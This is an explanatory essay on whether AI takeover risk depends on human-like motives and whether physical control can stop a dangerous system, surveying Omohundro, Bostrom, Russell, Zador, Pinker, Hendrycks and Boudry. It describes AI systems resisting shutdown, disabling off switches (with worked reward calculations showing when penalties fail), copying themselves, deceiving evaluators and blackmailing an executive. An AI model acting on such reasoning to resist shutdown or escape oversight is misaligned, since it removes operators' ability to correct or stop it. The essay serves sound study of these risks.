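# Does the risk of AI takeover rest on human-like motives, and can physical control prevent harm?

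## The two questions and the terms they use

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems gain control over human affairs and people cannot take it back. People who write about it disagree on two questions. Would an AI system need anything like human ambition or a fear of death to be a takeover risk? If a system did become dangerous, could people stop it by physical or engineered means, such as cutting its power, withholding chips, or building it to accept shutdown?

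The worry about AI takeover is about as old as computing, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised versions of it. Researchers now write more often of "loss of control". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some researchers find even human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report names three conditions for a loss of control: a system must be capable of undermining human control, it must have a propensity to use that capability, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. The question about motives concerns propensity, and the question about physical control mostly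 concerns opportunity. Physical control also affects capability, because whoever controls the supply of chips has some influence over what developers can train.

### How a language model becomes an agent

Most of the systems at issue are built around large language models. These are neural networks, mathematical structures in which data passes through many layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, which is learned in training rather than written by hand. In pretraining, developers run an enormous quantity of human writing, much of it from the internet, through the network and have it predict each next fragment of text from what came before. After a wrong prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right fragment slightly more likely. According to Bengio and colleagues, this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes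 weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text roughly as the people who wrote similar texts would.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on examples of the answers they want. They also use reinforcement learning, which scores each output and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may reflect human preferences between answers or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check on whether the answer is correct.

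No one has to type in a lasting goal at any point in this process. Developers choose texts, examples and scores, but they cannot fully predict the resulting behaviour. A system is misaligned when it has goals or behaviour that its developers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, but did not make it right more often.

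A model by itself takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when developers wrap it in software, called scaffolding, that treats some of its output as commands. For example, when the model outputs a request to open a web page or run a program, the scaffolding carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces the next step, and the loop repeats until the task ends or something fails. A memory store lets the loop continue after its history exceeds what the model can take in at once. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes capability as expanding from the performance of individual models to that of whole systems, made up of models, tools and environments. The whole system is also the better unit for thinking about takeover, because a model without tools can mislead its reader but cannot delete a file or rent a server.

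### Where a model physically exists

The parts of an AI system can be spread across several machines. Training produces a set of files containing the weights, which do nothing while stored on a disk. To run the model, someone loads the weights into the memory of chips, usually in a data centre that supplies power, cooling and fast links between the chips. Users reach the model over the internet. The scaffolding may run elsewhere, such as on a programmer's laptop, and the bank account or code that the agent works on may be in a third place.

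Weights can be copied like any other file. A company with millions of users runs many copies of one model at the same time, and stopping one copy leaves the rest running. Running a copy takes far less compute (computing work, counted in operations) than training the model did, so anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Developers publish the weights of "open-weight" models, so anyone with the hardware can run them, and Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such a model after its release.

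A model's capabilities can spread even if its weights are never copied. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself advance the state of the art, but it weakens any scheme that relies on guarding one set of files. People who want physical control over AI therefore have several possible targets, including electricity, chips, network links and the weights themselves, and one party rarely controls them all.

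### What it means for a system to have a goal

A woman driving to a wedding stops for petrol. Being at the wedding is her final goal, which she pursues for its own sake. Getting petrol is an instrumental goal, which she pursues only because it helps her get there. A man driving to a job interview needs petrol too. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals, such as staying switched on.

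To say that an AI system "has a goal", however, can mean several things, and arguments about takeover often slide from one to another.

The weakest claim is that the system behaves as if it had a goal. A chess program moves its queen out of danger, and an opponent who assumes that it wants to win will predict its moves better than one who studies its circuits. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance, which means assuming some beliefs and desires and working out what actions would follow. It works well enough for a dog in a room with unattended food. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares language models with animals to explain why the models are harder to interpret. People know an animal's drives fairly well beforehand (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations), so they can infer its beliefs from what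 it does. With a language model they are often unsure of both the drives and the beliefs, and the same output fits many combinations of the two. In ordinary conversation, there is also no firm line between what a model does and what it asserts.

Saying that a system has a stable goal, one that keeps guiding its behaviour when circumstances change, is a stronger claim. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that shows the difference. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. Everything the agent did during training was consistent with both seeking the coin and heading for that place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

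*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives another reason why good behaviour in familiar conditions is weak evidence about goals. A system with a misaligned goal may behave helpfully because doing so serves that goal. The paper also urges caution about alarming behaviour. It describes the evidence for deliberate "scheming", the covert pursuit of unintended goals, as still limited, often anecdotal, and hard to interpret without clear hypotheses and controls.

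The claim that a system has feelings is separate. A system could keep steering towards an outcome however circumstances changed, without experiencing anything.

The takeover argument requires an AI system to have a fairly stable goal, but not feelings. A system that acted as if it had a goal only in one familiar setting would not get very far, because taking control from people who are trying to keep it would mean pursuing the goal through many steps, despite setbacks and countermeasures. The goal doesn't have to be permanent or stored in the model's weights. Scaffolding that gives the model the same written instruction at every step might keep the goal stable enough for the length of a project.

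Bengio and colleagues define the capabilities relevant to loss of control, including deception, purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and make no assumption about consciousness. Whether a model can suffer has no direct bearing on whether engineers can regain control of their servers, though it may matter a great deal morally.

This also limits which claims count as anthropomorphism, the attribution of human motives or feelings to something without adequate evidence. Suppose a model shows shutdown resistance, meaning it acts to prevent or delay being switched off. It would be anthropomorphism to conclude that the model is afraid without further evidence of fear. But predicting that it will resist again in similar conditions is ordinary induction, which could be right or wrong whatever the model feels.

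### Systems that turn on their operators, and people who misuse systems

How well physical control works depends on who wants the system to stop. If a misaligned agent begins to act against the company running it, the operators want to stop it and have access to the machines. But they may not notice in time, and copies of the agent may already be running beyond their reach.

When someone has instructed an agent to do damage, the person best placed to switch it off does not want to, so others have to intervene. A cloud company might close the account, the police might seize the machines, or an earlier restriction might have kept that person from getting the chips. An off switch in the data centre is therefore mainly a remedy for misaligned agents, while limits on the supply of chips can constrain people who would never use the switch.

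The two cases can overlap, because a person might deliberately start something that nobody, including that person, can stop. Bengio and colleagues suggest that some people might direct a system to undermine human control out of malice, because they believe less human control over AI would be desirable, or because they have grown attached to AI systems and want to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons. How common such motives are, or will be, is very uncertain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists the deliberate release of highly agentic systems as a possible route to loss of control.

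Careless deployment is a more ordinary danger. An operator who means no harm may still connect an agent to an energy grid or a payment system with wider permissions than the job requires, and Bengio and colleagues expect that competitive pressure may lead companies to cut back on such safeguards. This operator would willingly use an off switch, but the damage may be complete before anyone does, or other services may depend on the system so much that shutting it down causes harm too. Such dependence becomes a greater problem if AI systems gradually gain economic and governmental influence, another route that the *Singapore Consensus* describes. In a gradual loss of control, there may be no single moment when switching something off looks like the obvious response.

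### What AI agents can do in late 2026

These distinctions would matter little in practice if agents could not work on a task for long. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates a task by how long a human expert would need to do it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) compares two models released two and a half months apart. The earlier model succeeded about half the time on software tasks of roughly five hours, and the later model did so on tasks of roughly twelve hours, although the 95% confidence interval for the later figure was 5.3 to 66 hours.

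OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company had a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such systems still fail often. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) notes that part of the gain may have come from better choices about what to delegate.

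Agents do worse on tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, ran seven models on 36 long research tasks and likened them to engineering optimisers, because they could build practical solutions, mostly by adapting or combining known techniques, but rarely produced a new method.

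Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends before December 2025, wrote that agents could not yet work autonomously for as long as a loss of control would require. The *Singapore Consensus* repeated in August 2026 that capabilities were still insufficient. That conclusion is less well supported now that agents finish longer tasks, but their weakness on open-ended work still supports it.

There are four positions on the two questions. One is that people who fear AI takeover are projecting onto machines the drives for dominance and survival that evolution gave humans. Many researchers disagree, holding that even without such drives, a system pursuing almost any goal could have reason to resist shutdown or gain power (the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes). Others argue that models learn human motives from the human writing in their training data and may come to act on them. A fourth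 group thinks that people can engineer limits into AI systems, and into the hardware that runs them, whatever the systems' motives are.

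## The case that fear of AI takeover projects human motives

Some scientists who study minds and brains think that fear of AI takeover rests on a mistake about psychology. They argue that people expect any sufficiently intelligent machine to compete for power because intelligent humans do. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made this case in the 2019 *Scientific American* article "Don't Fear the Terminator."

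### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. On this definition, intelligence helps an agent reach a goal but doesn't supply the goal. They compare it to horns, which help an animal fight without making it want to.

Zador and LeCun use evolution to explain why intelligence and the desire for power seem to go together. Intelligence spread among animals because it helped them survive and reproduce, and natural selection also built those aims into their nervous systems as instincts. Among our often violent primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals gain social dominance, which brought them more offspring. Humans therefore inherited both intelligence and a desire for power. AI systems have no such ancestry and never needed a survival instinct, so Zador and LeCun conclude that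 AI's intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

Zador and LeCun argue, with some evidence from other intelligent animals, that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance, although males sometimes fight over them. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate.

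The contrast between the sexes is good evidence because a difference in intelligence is unlikely to explain it. But every animal in the comparison evolved, and a female elephant with no interest in rank will still run from a predator. The comparison shows that intelligence can exist without a drive for dominance, but not that it can exist without self-preservation. Zador and LeCun have to rely on their account of where instincts come from to support that second claim.

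The psychologist Steven Pinker reaches the same conclusion in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay also published in 2019. He thinks people who fear subjugation by machines confuse intelligence with motivation. He argues that human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because it evolved through natural selection, which is competitive, but that no law requires intelligent agents to become megalomaniacs.

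Pinker also responds to a newer fear, that an AI system with no wish for power might do terrible harm by pursuing one goal regardless of everything else. For example, a system told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town. Pinker calls such scenarios self-refuting because they assume that engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to give it control without testing it. They also assume that the machine could work out how to rewire brains but not what its users meant. Pinker argues that intelligence includes weighing conflicting goals and interpreting a speaker's intentions, so pursuing one goal literally and ignoring everything else would show a lack of intelligence.

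This fits badly with Pinker's first argument. If being smart is not the same as wanting something, a system could understand that the townspeople do not want to drown and still have no aim that would stop it from flooding them. The point about testing is stronger, because engineers test their systems and would probably catch a crude misunderstanding. But tests may miss a subtler flaw. The agent that kept heading for the coin's old location had behaved perfectly until researchers moved the coin.

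Part of the essay is also out of date. Pinker described AI systems as limited to narrow problems that need no stepwise or abstract reasoning, but agents now complete research tasks that take hours. His argument about motives does not depend on that description.

This argument has a logical gap, though. Ruling out an evolved survival instinct does not show that an AI system will never resist shutdown or seek control. Such behaviour might instead come from reasoning about how to reach a goal, imitating human writing, a badly chosen training score, or somebody's instructions. Zador, LeCun and Pinker do establish that nobody can infer ambition from intelligence alone, so anyone who predicts a takeover has to say where the motive, or something that works like one, would come from.

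### Whether competition selects for selfish AI

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks gave the most direct answer, arguing that natural selection does act on AI. The biologist Richard Lewontin had reduced natural selection to three conditions, none of which requires genes: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks argued that AI systems meet all three, because many different systems exist, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. He expected companies and governments competing with their rivals to adopt the most effective agents, and he expected those agents to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by moral rules, even if nobody wanted selfish AI.

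In a 2025 reply, *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but doubt that much follows. They borrow the idea of "Darwinian spaces" from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats natural selection as a matter of degree. He places each evolving population along several dimensions, such as how faithfully its members copy themselves and how far their success depends on their own features rather than luck. Bacteria in a dish would be a clear case of Darwinian evolution, and human empires would be a marginal one because they grow and shrink but do not clearly reproduce.

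AI development differs from textbook evolution in several ways. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so the lineages of their systems mix, and designers can replace a whole system at once instead of changing it in small steps. Most important to Boudry and Friederich, intelligent agents do the selecting. Lewontin's conditions apply whether a breeder chooses which animals reproduce or a harsh winter kills some of them. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses this broad definition to show that AI undergoes natural selection, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses.

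Boudry and Friederich propose domestication as an alternative model, and define it by human control over reproduction. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from breeding. Those dogs evolved through variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction, as wolves did, but became tamer. AI developers likewise decide which systems to build, release and discard, and they have reasons to weed out any that seem selfish or deceitful. But the result depends on what the breeder wants. People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality, so Boudry and Friederich warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe".

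They also deny that commercial rivalry must erode safety. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about crashes, regulators set standards and courts award damages. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and engineers understand its workings less well. But they argue that people can direct selection without understanding its mechanism, as breeders did for millennia with no knowledge of genetics.

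Market selection can still produce traits that nobody chose. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes populations of twenty agents that all ran on the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent earned 100 units of currency for answering an arithmetic problem. The researchers replaced agents that went bankrupt with new ones, whose instructions were reworded copies of those used by the most profitable survivors.

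In one market, agents lost 500 units for each wrong answer, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over ten runs. In the other, agents paid for every token (fragment of text) they produced but not for mistakes, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The instructions that spread there were to show no working, and the model is much worse at long multiplication when it does not write out the steps. The agents could not have been scheming, because they had no memory and nobody told them the payment rules.

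The result is evidence against the idea that selectors simply get what they select for. It gives much weaker support to Hendrycks's conclusion, because the trait that spread was quick, careless arithmetic rather than a drive for power, and because a customer who checked the answers would have stopped paying for them.

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) work out mathematically when selection would favour AI that benefits people. In their model, each system in a lineage helps people with an inherited probability *f* and otherwise uses its resources to copy itself. Selection favours the value of *f* that gives the lineage the fastest long-run compound growth.

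Helping slows a lineage's growth in normal times. But systems in one lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can hit most of them at once, and people then decide which systems to restore. Because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, one near-total loss can cancel the gains of many generations. Helpfulness therefore works as insurance against such a loss, provided people restore the helpful systems.

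The insurance loses its value if people cannot tell which systems are helpful, or if the systems learn to restore themselves. In the model, once systems can repair themselves well enough, selection favours no helpfulness at all, even when people's judgement is perfect. People may also stop checking, because the work falls on the checkers while everyone shares the benefit. The model cannot be used to estimate how close real systems are to these thresholds. It does suggest that domestication lasts only while people maintain it, which Boudry and Friederich's comparison with dogs makes easy to forget.

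### Systems that escape their breeders

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems copy themselves without human supervision and compete for money and computing time. Blind selection could then shape the systems, as it does domestic animals that have gone feral. After many generations, the systems might strive for dominance and aggressively resist being switched off.

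The disagreement is about how near this is. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning, *Evolvable AI*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. Cheating and parasitism reliably appear in ecosystem scenarios, even among very simple programs such as those in Tierra, a sealed digital environment where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

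They doubt that the history of animal breeding is much comfort. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, farmers selected for traits that didn't affect their ability to control their animals. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or escape. Any imperfect control also favours systems that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

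In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that programmers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades without making them harder to control. He also argues that selection is not blind just because many people do the selecting, since thousands of medieval farmers with different tastes bred crops and dogs. Müller and colleagues present the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of agents that rewrite their own code, as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry classes it as breeding because its designers chose the programming tests that determine which agents have offspring.

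Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) maintain in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong too, because tests of outward behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting security flaws in other machines. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but it removes one of the barriers between a breeder scenario and an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators have no measurable way to tell when a system has crossed from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem.

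The two sides are closer on policy. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and elsewhere calls it plausible that some will eventually get loose. Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Boudry acknowledges in a footnote that humans, a uniquely intelligent species, are an exception because they drove several large mammals to extinction, but replies that feral AI would face well-behaved AI systems working for people. Human safety would then depend on those systems continuing to serve people and staying roughly as capable as the feral ones.

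Boudry and Friederich also argue that AI systems directing their own improvement would choose changes deliberately, so blind selection would not make them selfish. That may be right, but a system that chooses deliberately can still pursue the wrong objective. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a companion to Lo and Zhao's paper, warns that self-directed improvement may lead systems more quickly to whatever behaviour a mistaken objective favours.

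### Whether a machine's goals are like an animal's

Boudry and Friederich explicitly left instrumental convergence out of their paper, although it is probably the more influential argument for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown. Boudry addressed it in a 2026 essay for Human Progress. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had summed up the thesis by saying that a robot can't fetch coffee if it is dead. Boudry replies that this depends on an ambiguity in the word "goal". An animal keeps its goals in every situation because they ultimately derive from survival and reproduction, whereas a chess program's goal covers one game, or even one move. No chess program resists being unplugged when it is about to win.

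Future systems may have more complex aims, but Boudry thinks developers can and should keep those aims conditional and limited in time. A system would pursue its task only while it was running, and always subject to further instructions. Developers could also cut its reward to zero if it resisted shutdown in any way. In a well-known experiment, a model blackmailed an executive who planned to replace it. Boudry interprets this as role-play drawn from human stories, but still thinks the ability to act out such a role is reason enough to deny today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts.

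This extension shows that a system can have a goal, in a useful sense, without any tendency to protect itself. However, the chess program is weak evidence about more capable agents. It has no information about its power supply and no move that could protect that supply, so it would do nothing to prevent a shutdown whatever kind of goal it had. Boudry and Friederich themselves observe that chess programs lack "situational awareness", meaning any grasp of what they are and how they interact with the world. They also report that developers are widely expected to have strong incentives to build systems that have it.

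Boudry quotes Pinker's observation that one highly advanced form of intelligence, women, evolved without the urge to conquer. Boudry adds in a footnote that women still want to stay alive and will not let other people rewrite their goals. This raises a further difficulty for the projection argument, because those are two of the main behaviours predicted by the instrumental convergence thesis, and neither requires a desire to dominate. Boudry attributes them to evolution, but under that thesis a sufficiently capable planner could arrive at them by reasoning.

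The proposal for conditional goals is also advice to developers, and training may not produce the goals they intend. To penalise resistance to shutdown, they would have to recognise it. In Lo and Zhao's model, strong penalties combined with imperfect evaluation can favour systems that only appear to comply.

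## The case that pursuing a goal is enough

Zador, LeCun and Pinker argue that a machine without evolved instincts has no motive of its own for resisting people. The best-known reply comes from the computer scientists Steve Omohundro and Stuart Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They hold that a system with almost any goal could protect itself and gather resources because doing so helps it reach the goal. They do not assume that machines will be ambitious, resentful or afraid of death.

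### The chess robot

Omohundro made the argument in a 2008 paper, "The Basic AI Drives", and in a short talk the same year, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). His example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if it is unplugged, so if it picks whichever action leads to the most chess, it will try to stay plugged in. More computing power would improve its play, which gives it a reason to break into other machines. It also has a reason to resist anyone who tries to make it care about draughts as well, because it would then play less chess.

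The talk defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, without reference to feelings or ancestry. Some critics called the argument anthropomorphic or said that it held only for evolved creatures. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, replied that the same logic applies to companies, committees and bacteria. But bacteria evolved and companies consist of people, so these examples do little to answer the critics, and the argument has to rest on its logic.

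Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, defines a "drive" as a tendency that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts it. In the paper's version of the chess robot story, an engineer keeps trying to unplug the robot, and it becomes a killer because its designers put nothing in its goal that counts against murder. Omohundro proposes giving systems cooperative goals and backing these with laws and enforcement. He doubts that simple prohibitions would work. For instance, a system with an aversion to rewriting its own code might build a second system to run the improved version.

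Real systems may be too muddled to pursue a goal this consistently, but Omohundro argues that inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever without being any better off. He expects a system that can inspect and rewrite itself to remove such flaws until it maximises expected utility, which means giving every outcome a number, weighting the numbers by probability, and choosing the action with the highest average. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, is more cautious, because an agent with inconsistent beliefs about probabilities loses little if it never meets anyone who exploits them, and removing every inconsistency takes effort.

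*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the moves it searches through. Like Boudry's objection, this is true of existing programs. But Omohundro's robot is hypothetical, and it can represent its own plug and predict what happens if someone pulls it.

### Any goal with any intelligence

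Bostrom opens his paper by warning against anthropomorphism. He thinks an AI system's motives could be less human than an alien's, because an alien would presumably have evolved and might care about food, injury or its offspring. An AI system need not care about any of these, and its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

This example rests on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Zador and LeCun hold nearly the same view but take comfort from it. Bostrom adds that an intelligent machine need not have any goal that people value, and he warns against expecting intelligence to bring benevolence or humility. The thesis covers which combinations are possible,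 not how likely developers are to build any particular one.

Bostrom's second thesis is instrumental convergence, and he names five instrumental goals. An agent is more likely to succeed if it continues to exist, keeps the same final goals, gets better at thinking, has better technology, and has more resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He notes that most people file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. They file because not filing would interfere with other things they want.

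A creature with a survival instinct may cling to life even when survival serves no other purpose, whereas a pure planner would give up its existence if that served its goal. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, compares this to a chess program that usually protects its pawns but sacrifices one when that leads to checkmate. Bostrom likewise expects software that can copy itself to give priority to keeping its goals intact over preserving any particular copy. Switching off one copy might therefore be easy but leave the operator no safer.

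Bostrom attaches several conditions to the thesis. The argument for self-preservation applies to goals that extend some way into the future, and an agent facing rivals of similar power may not benefit from grabbing resources. Arbital's entry describes convergence as a default to which developers could deliberately build exceptions.

Even a modest goal could lead an agent to keep using resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could recount them again and again, because each check would make it slightly more confident that it had succeeded. It would stop only if checking had a downside or if it had something better to do. Boudry's advice to give systems limited goals would therefore have to apply to the effort they put in as well as to the task.

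### Fetching the coffee

Russell made the argument famous with the coffee-fetching robot that Boudry criticised. In slides for a 2017 conference, he lists "Don't put in 'human' goals like self-preservation" among the inadequate responses to AI risk.

Russell gave a more exact version in 2019, when he and several other researchers argued under LeCun's Facebook post of the *Scientific American* article. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability of each result, and the rewards. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off first, and it has a button that disables the person. Russell said the best solution always includes pressing the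 button, however small the chance of the robot being switched off.

In a milder version of the example, the robot can disable its own off switch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delivering the coffee is worth *R* and there is a 0.1 probability that someone switches the robot off first. Disabling the switch takes time and energy, which reduces the reward by 0.01. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is 0.9*R*. If it disables the switch, it always succeeds and gets *R* − 0.01. When *R* is 1, the expected reward is 0.9 with the switch left alone and 0.99 with it disabled, so the robot disables it.

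The designers might respond by subtracting a penalty of 1 whenever the robot disables the switch.

| The robot's choice | Expected reward if *R* = 1 | Expected reward if *R* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.9 | 90 |
| Disable it, no penalty | 0.99 | 99.99 |
| Disable it, penalty of 1 | −0.01 | 98.99 |

The penalty works when the coffee is worth 1, but not when it is worth 100. Disabling the switch then gains the robot 9.99 before the penalty, which is more than the penalty takes away, so the robot still disables it. With these numbers, the penalty stops working once *R* exceeds 10.1. Designers who choose a fixed penalty therefore need to know in advance the most that the robot's task could ever be worth.

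Russell's phrase "however small" is right only if pressing the button doesn't lower the robot's score. If pressing it loses 0.01 points and fetching the coffee earns 1, the robot has no reason to press it when the probability of being switched off is below 1%.

The robot disables the switch even though nothing in this calculation represents fear, ambition or the value of its own life. This shows that a machine can resist being switched off without having a survival instinct. Researchers have since tried to prove similar results for large classes of goals, but critics dispute what their theorems show.

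The example assumes that the robot's goal is fixed, that the robot knows about the switch and can act on it, and that it has no other goals. Russell defended the first assumption in the 2019 exchange by saying that developers build systems with fixed objectives all the time, and gave the example of social media software that maximised clicks. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook gave up that objective, and Russell took this as proof that a company had put the wrong objective into a powerful system. But Facebook was able to change it, so the example is better evidence that developers choose bad objectives than that they cannot change them. The assumption also fits language models less well than click-maximising software, because a finished model need not be trying to maximise the score used in its training.

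*Fetch The Coffee!*, an essay written in response to the debate, argues that the example conflates two different robots. One is little more than a trolley with a cup holder, and its programmers have written coffee-fetching directly into its objective. The mathematics applies to this robot, but it can't do much harm. The other is a general assistant that can work out from context whose coffee the speaker means, how much to bring, and why a photograph of coffee won't do. This robot might be dangerous, but the essay argues that it would be odd to suppose it would get all of this right and then conclude that killing somebody on the way was fine.

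This is a fair complaint about Russell's claim that the matter is simple, but it doesn't remove the risk, because the assistant might understand people's wishes and still not act on them, as with Pinker's dam. The essay argues that the assistant's actual objective would be to fulfil requests, so it would need to understand them correctly. One reader replied that the danger would then lie in that objective, since a system that maximised fulfilled requests might do best by breeding creatures that made very easy ones. Neither the toy problem nor the essay can settle whether training gives an assistant an objective that includes people's unstated wishes.

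### Whether attacking people would be the best plan

In 2019, Zador raised a different objection, asking why disabling the human should count as the robot's best solution. He argued that attacking people is risky unless the robot is all-powerful, because they may retaliate or may have built other robots to protect them. An all-powerful robot would have endless gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch.

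Russell answered that killing the human was the best solution to the problem as he had defined it, and that Zador had changed the problem. He added that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid. Zador replied that killing the human was like answering 642 and −638 when asked for two numbers that add up to 4. It is a solution, but not a natural or likely one. He thought people focus on killing because it is one of the ways humans usually solve problems.

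Adding retaliation to the coffee example shows when this objection holds. Suppose that people retaliate with probability *q* if the robot disables the switch, and that the robot loses the coffee if they do. Disabling the switch is then worth (1 − *q*)*R* − 0.01. The robot leaves the switch alone if *q* is above 0.09 when *R* is 1, or above 0.0999 when *R* is 100. Unlike the fixed penalty, this deterrent does not weaken as the coffee becomes more valuable, because the loss from retaliation grows with the coffee's value. But it works only while people can retaliate, and a more capable robot might find ways to reduce *q*.

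Shulman (2010) had already made a similar point about AI systems that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of success. The less likely an attack is to succeed, the better cooperation looks. One of his suggestions is to build systems whose demands for resources people could easily meet, so the systems would have little to gain from aggression.

Arbital's entry is sympathetic to Russell's side, but it contains a rule that supports Zador. An action is not a convergent strategy just because it would help with a goal, since some other action might help more. A $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but so would a $400 ticket. By this standard, "attack people" is a much weaker candidate for a convergent strategy than "keep running". Zador therefore has a good case against assuming that a machine would turn violent, but a weaker one against shutdown resistance,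 since his own force field is a form of it.

### Indifference instead of hatred

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for two decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity without any ill will. The economist Bryan Caplan, a sceptic, debated this with him in 2016. Caplan quotes Yudkowsky's standard example of a machine whose only goal is making paperclips. It does not hate people, but it could use the atoms in their bodies. Caplan agreed that AI systems are not "automatically nice", but found much of the rest too full of jargon to judge.

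Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an essay on the book's website, they warn against both anthropomorphism and the opposite mistake, which they call "mechanomorphism": thinking of an AI system as a mere machine that can do only what seems mechanical.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject two mistaken ways of thinking about AI, even when the conclusion suits them. They call it anthropomorphic to predict that AI systems will turn on humanity out of anger at having worked without pay, because a machine can be intelligent without the brain circuitry behind human vengefulness. They call it mechanomorphic to imagine a system that carries on with its task like a runaway lawnmower, never realising that people wanted something else. They argue that a system that was good at predicting the world would know exactly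 what its operators meant, but they worry that it wouldn't care.

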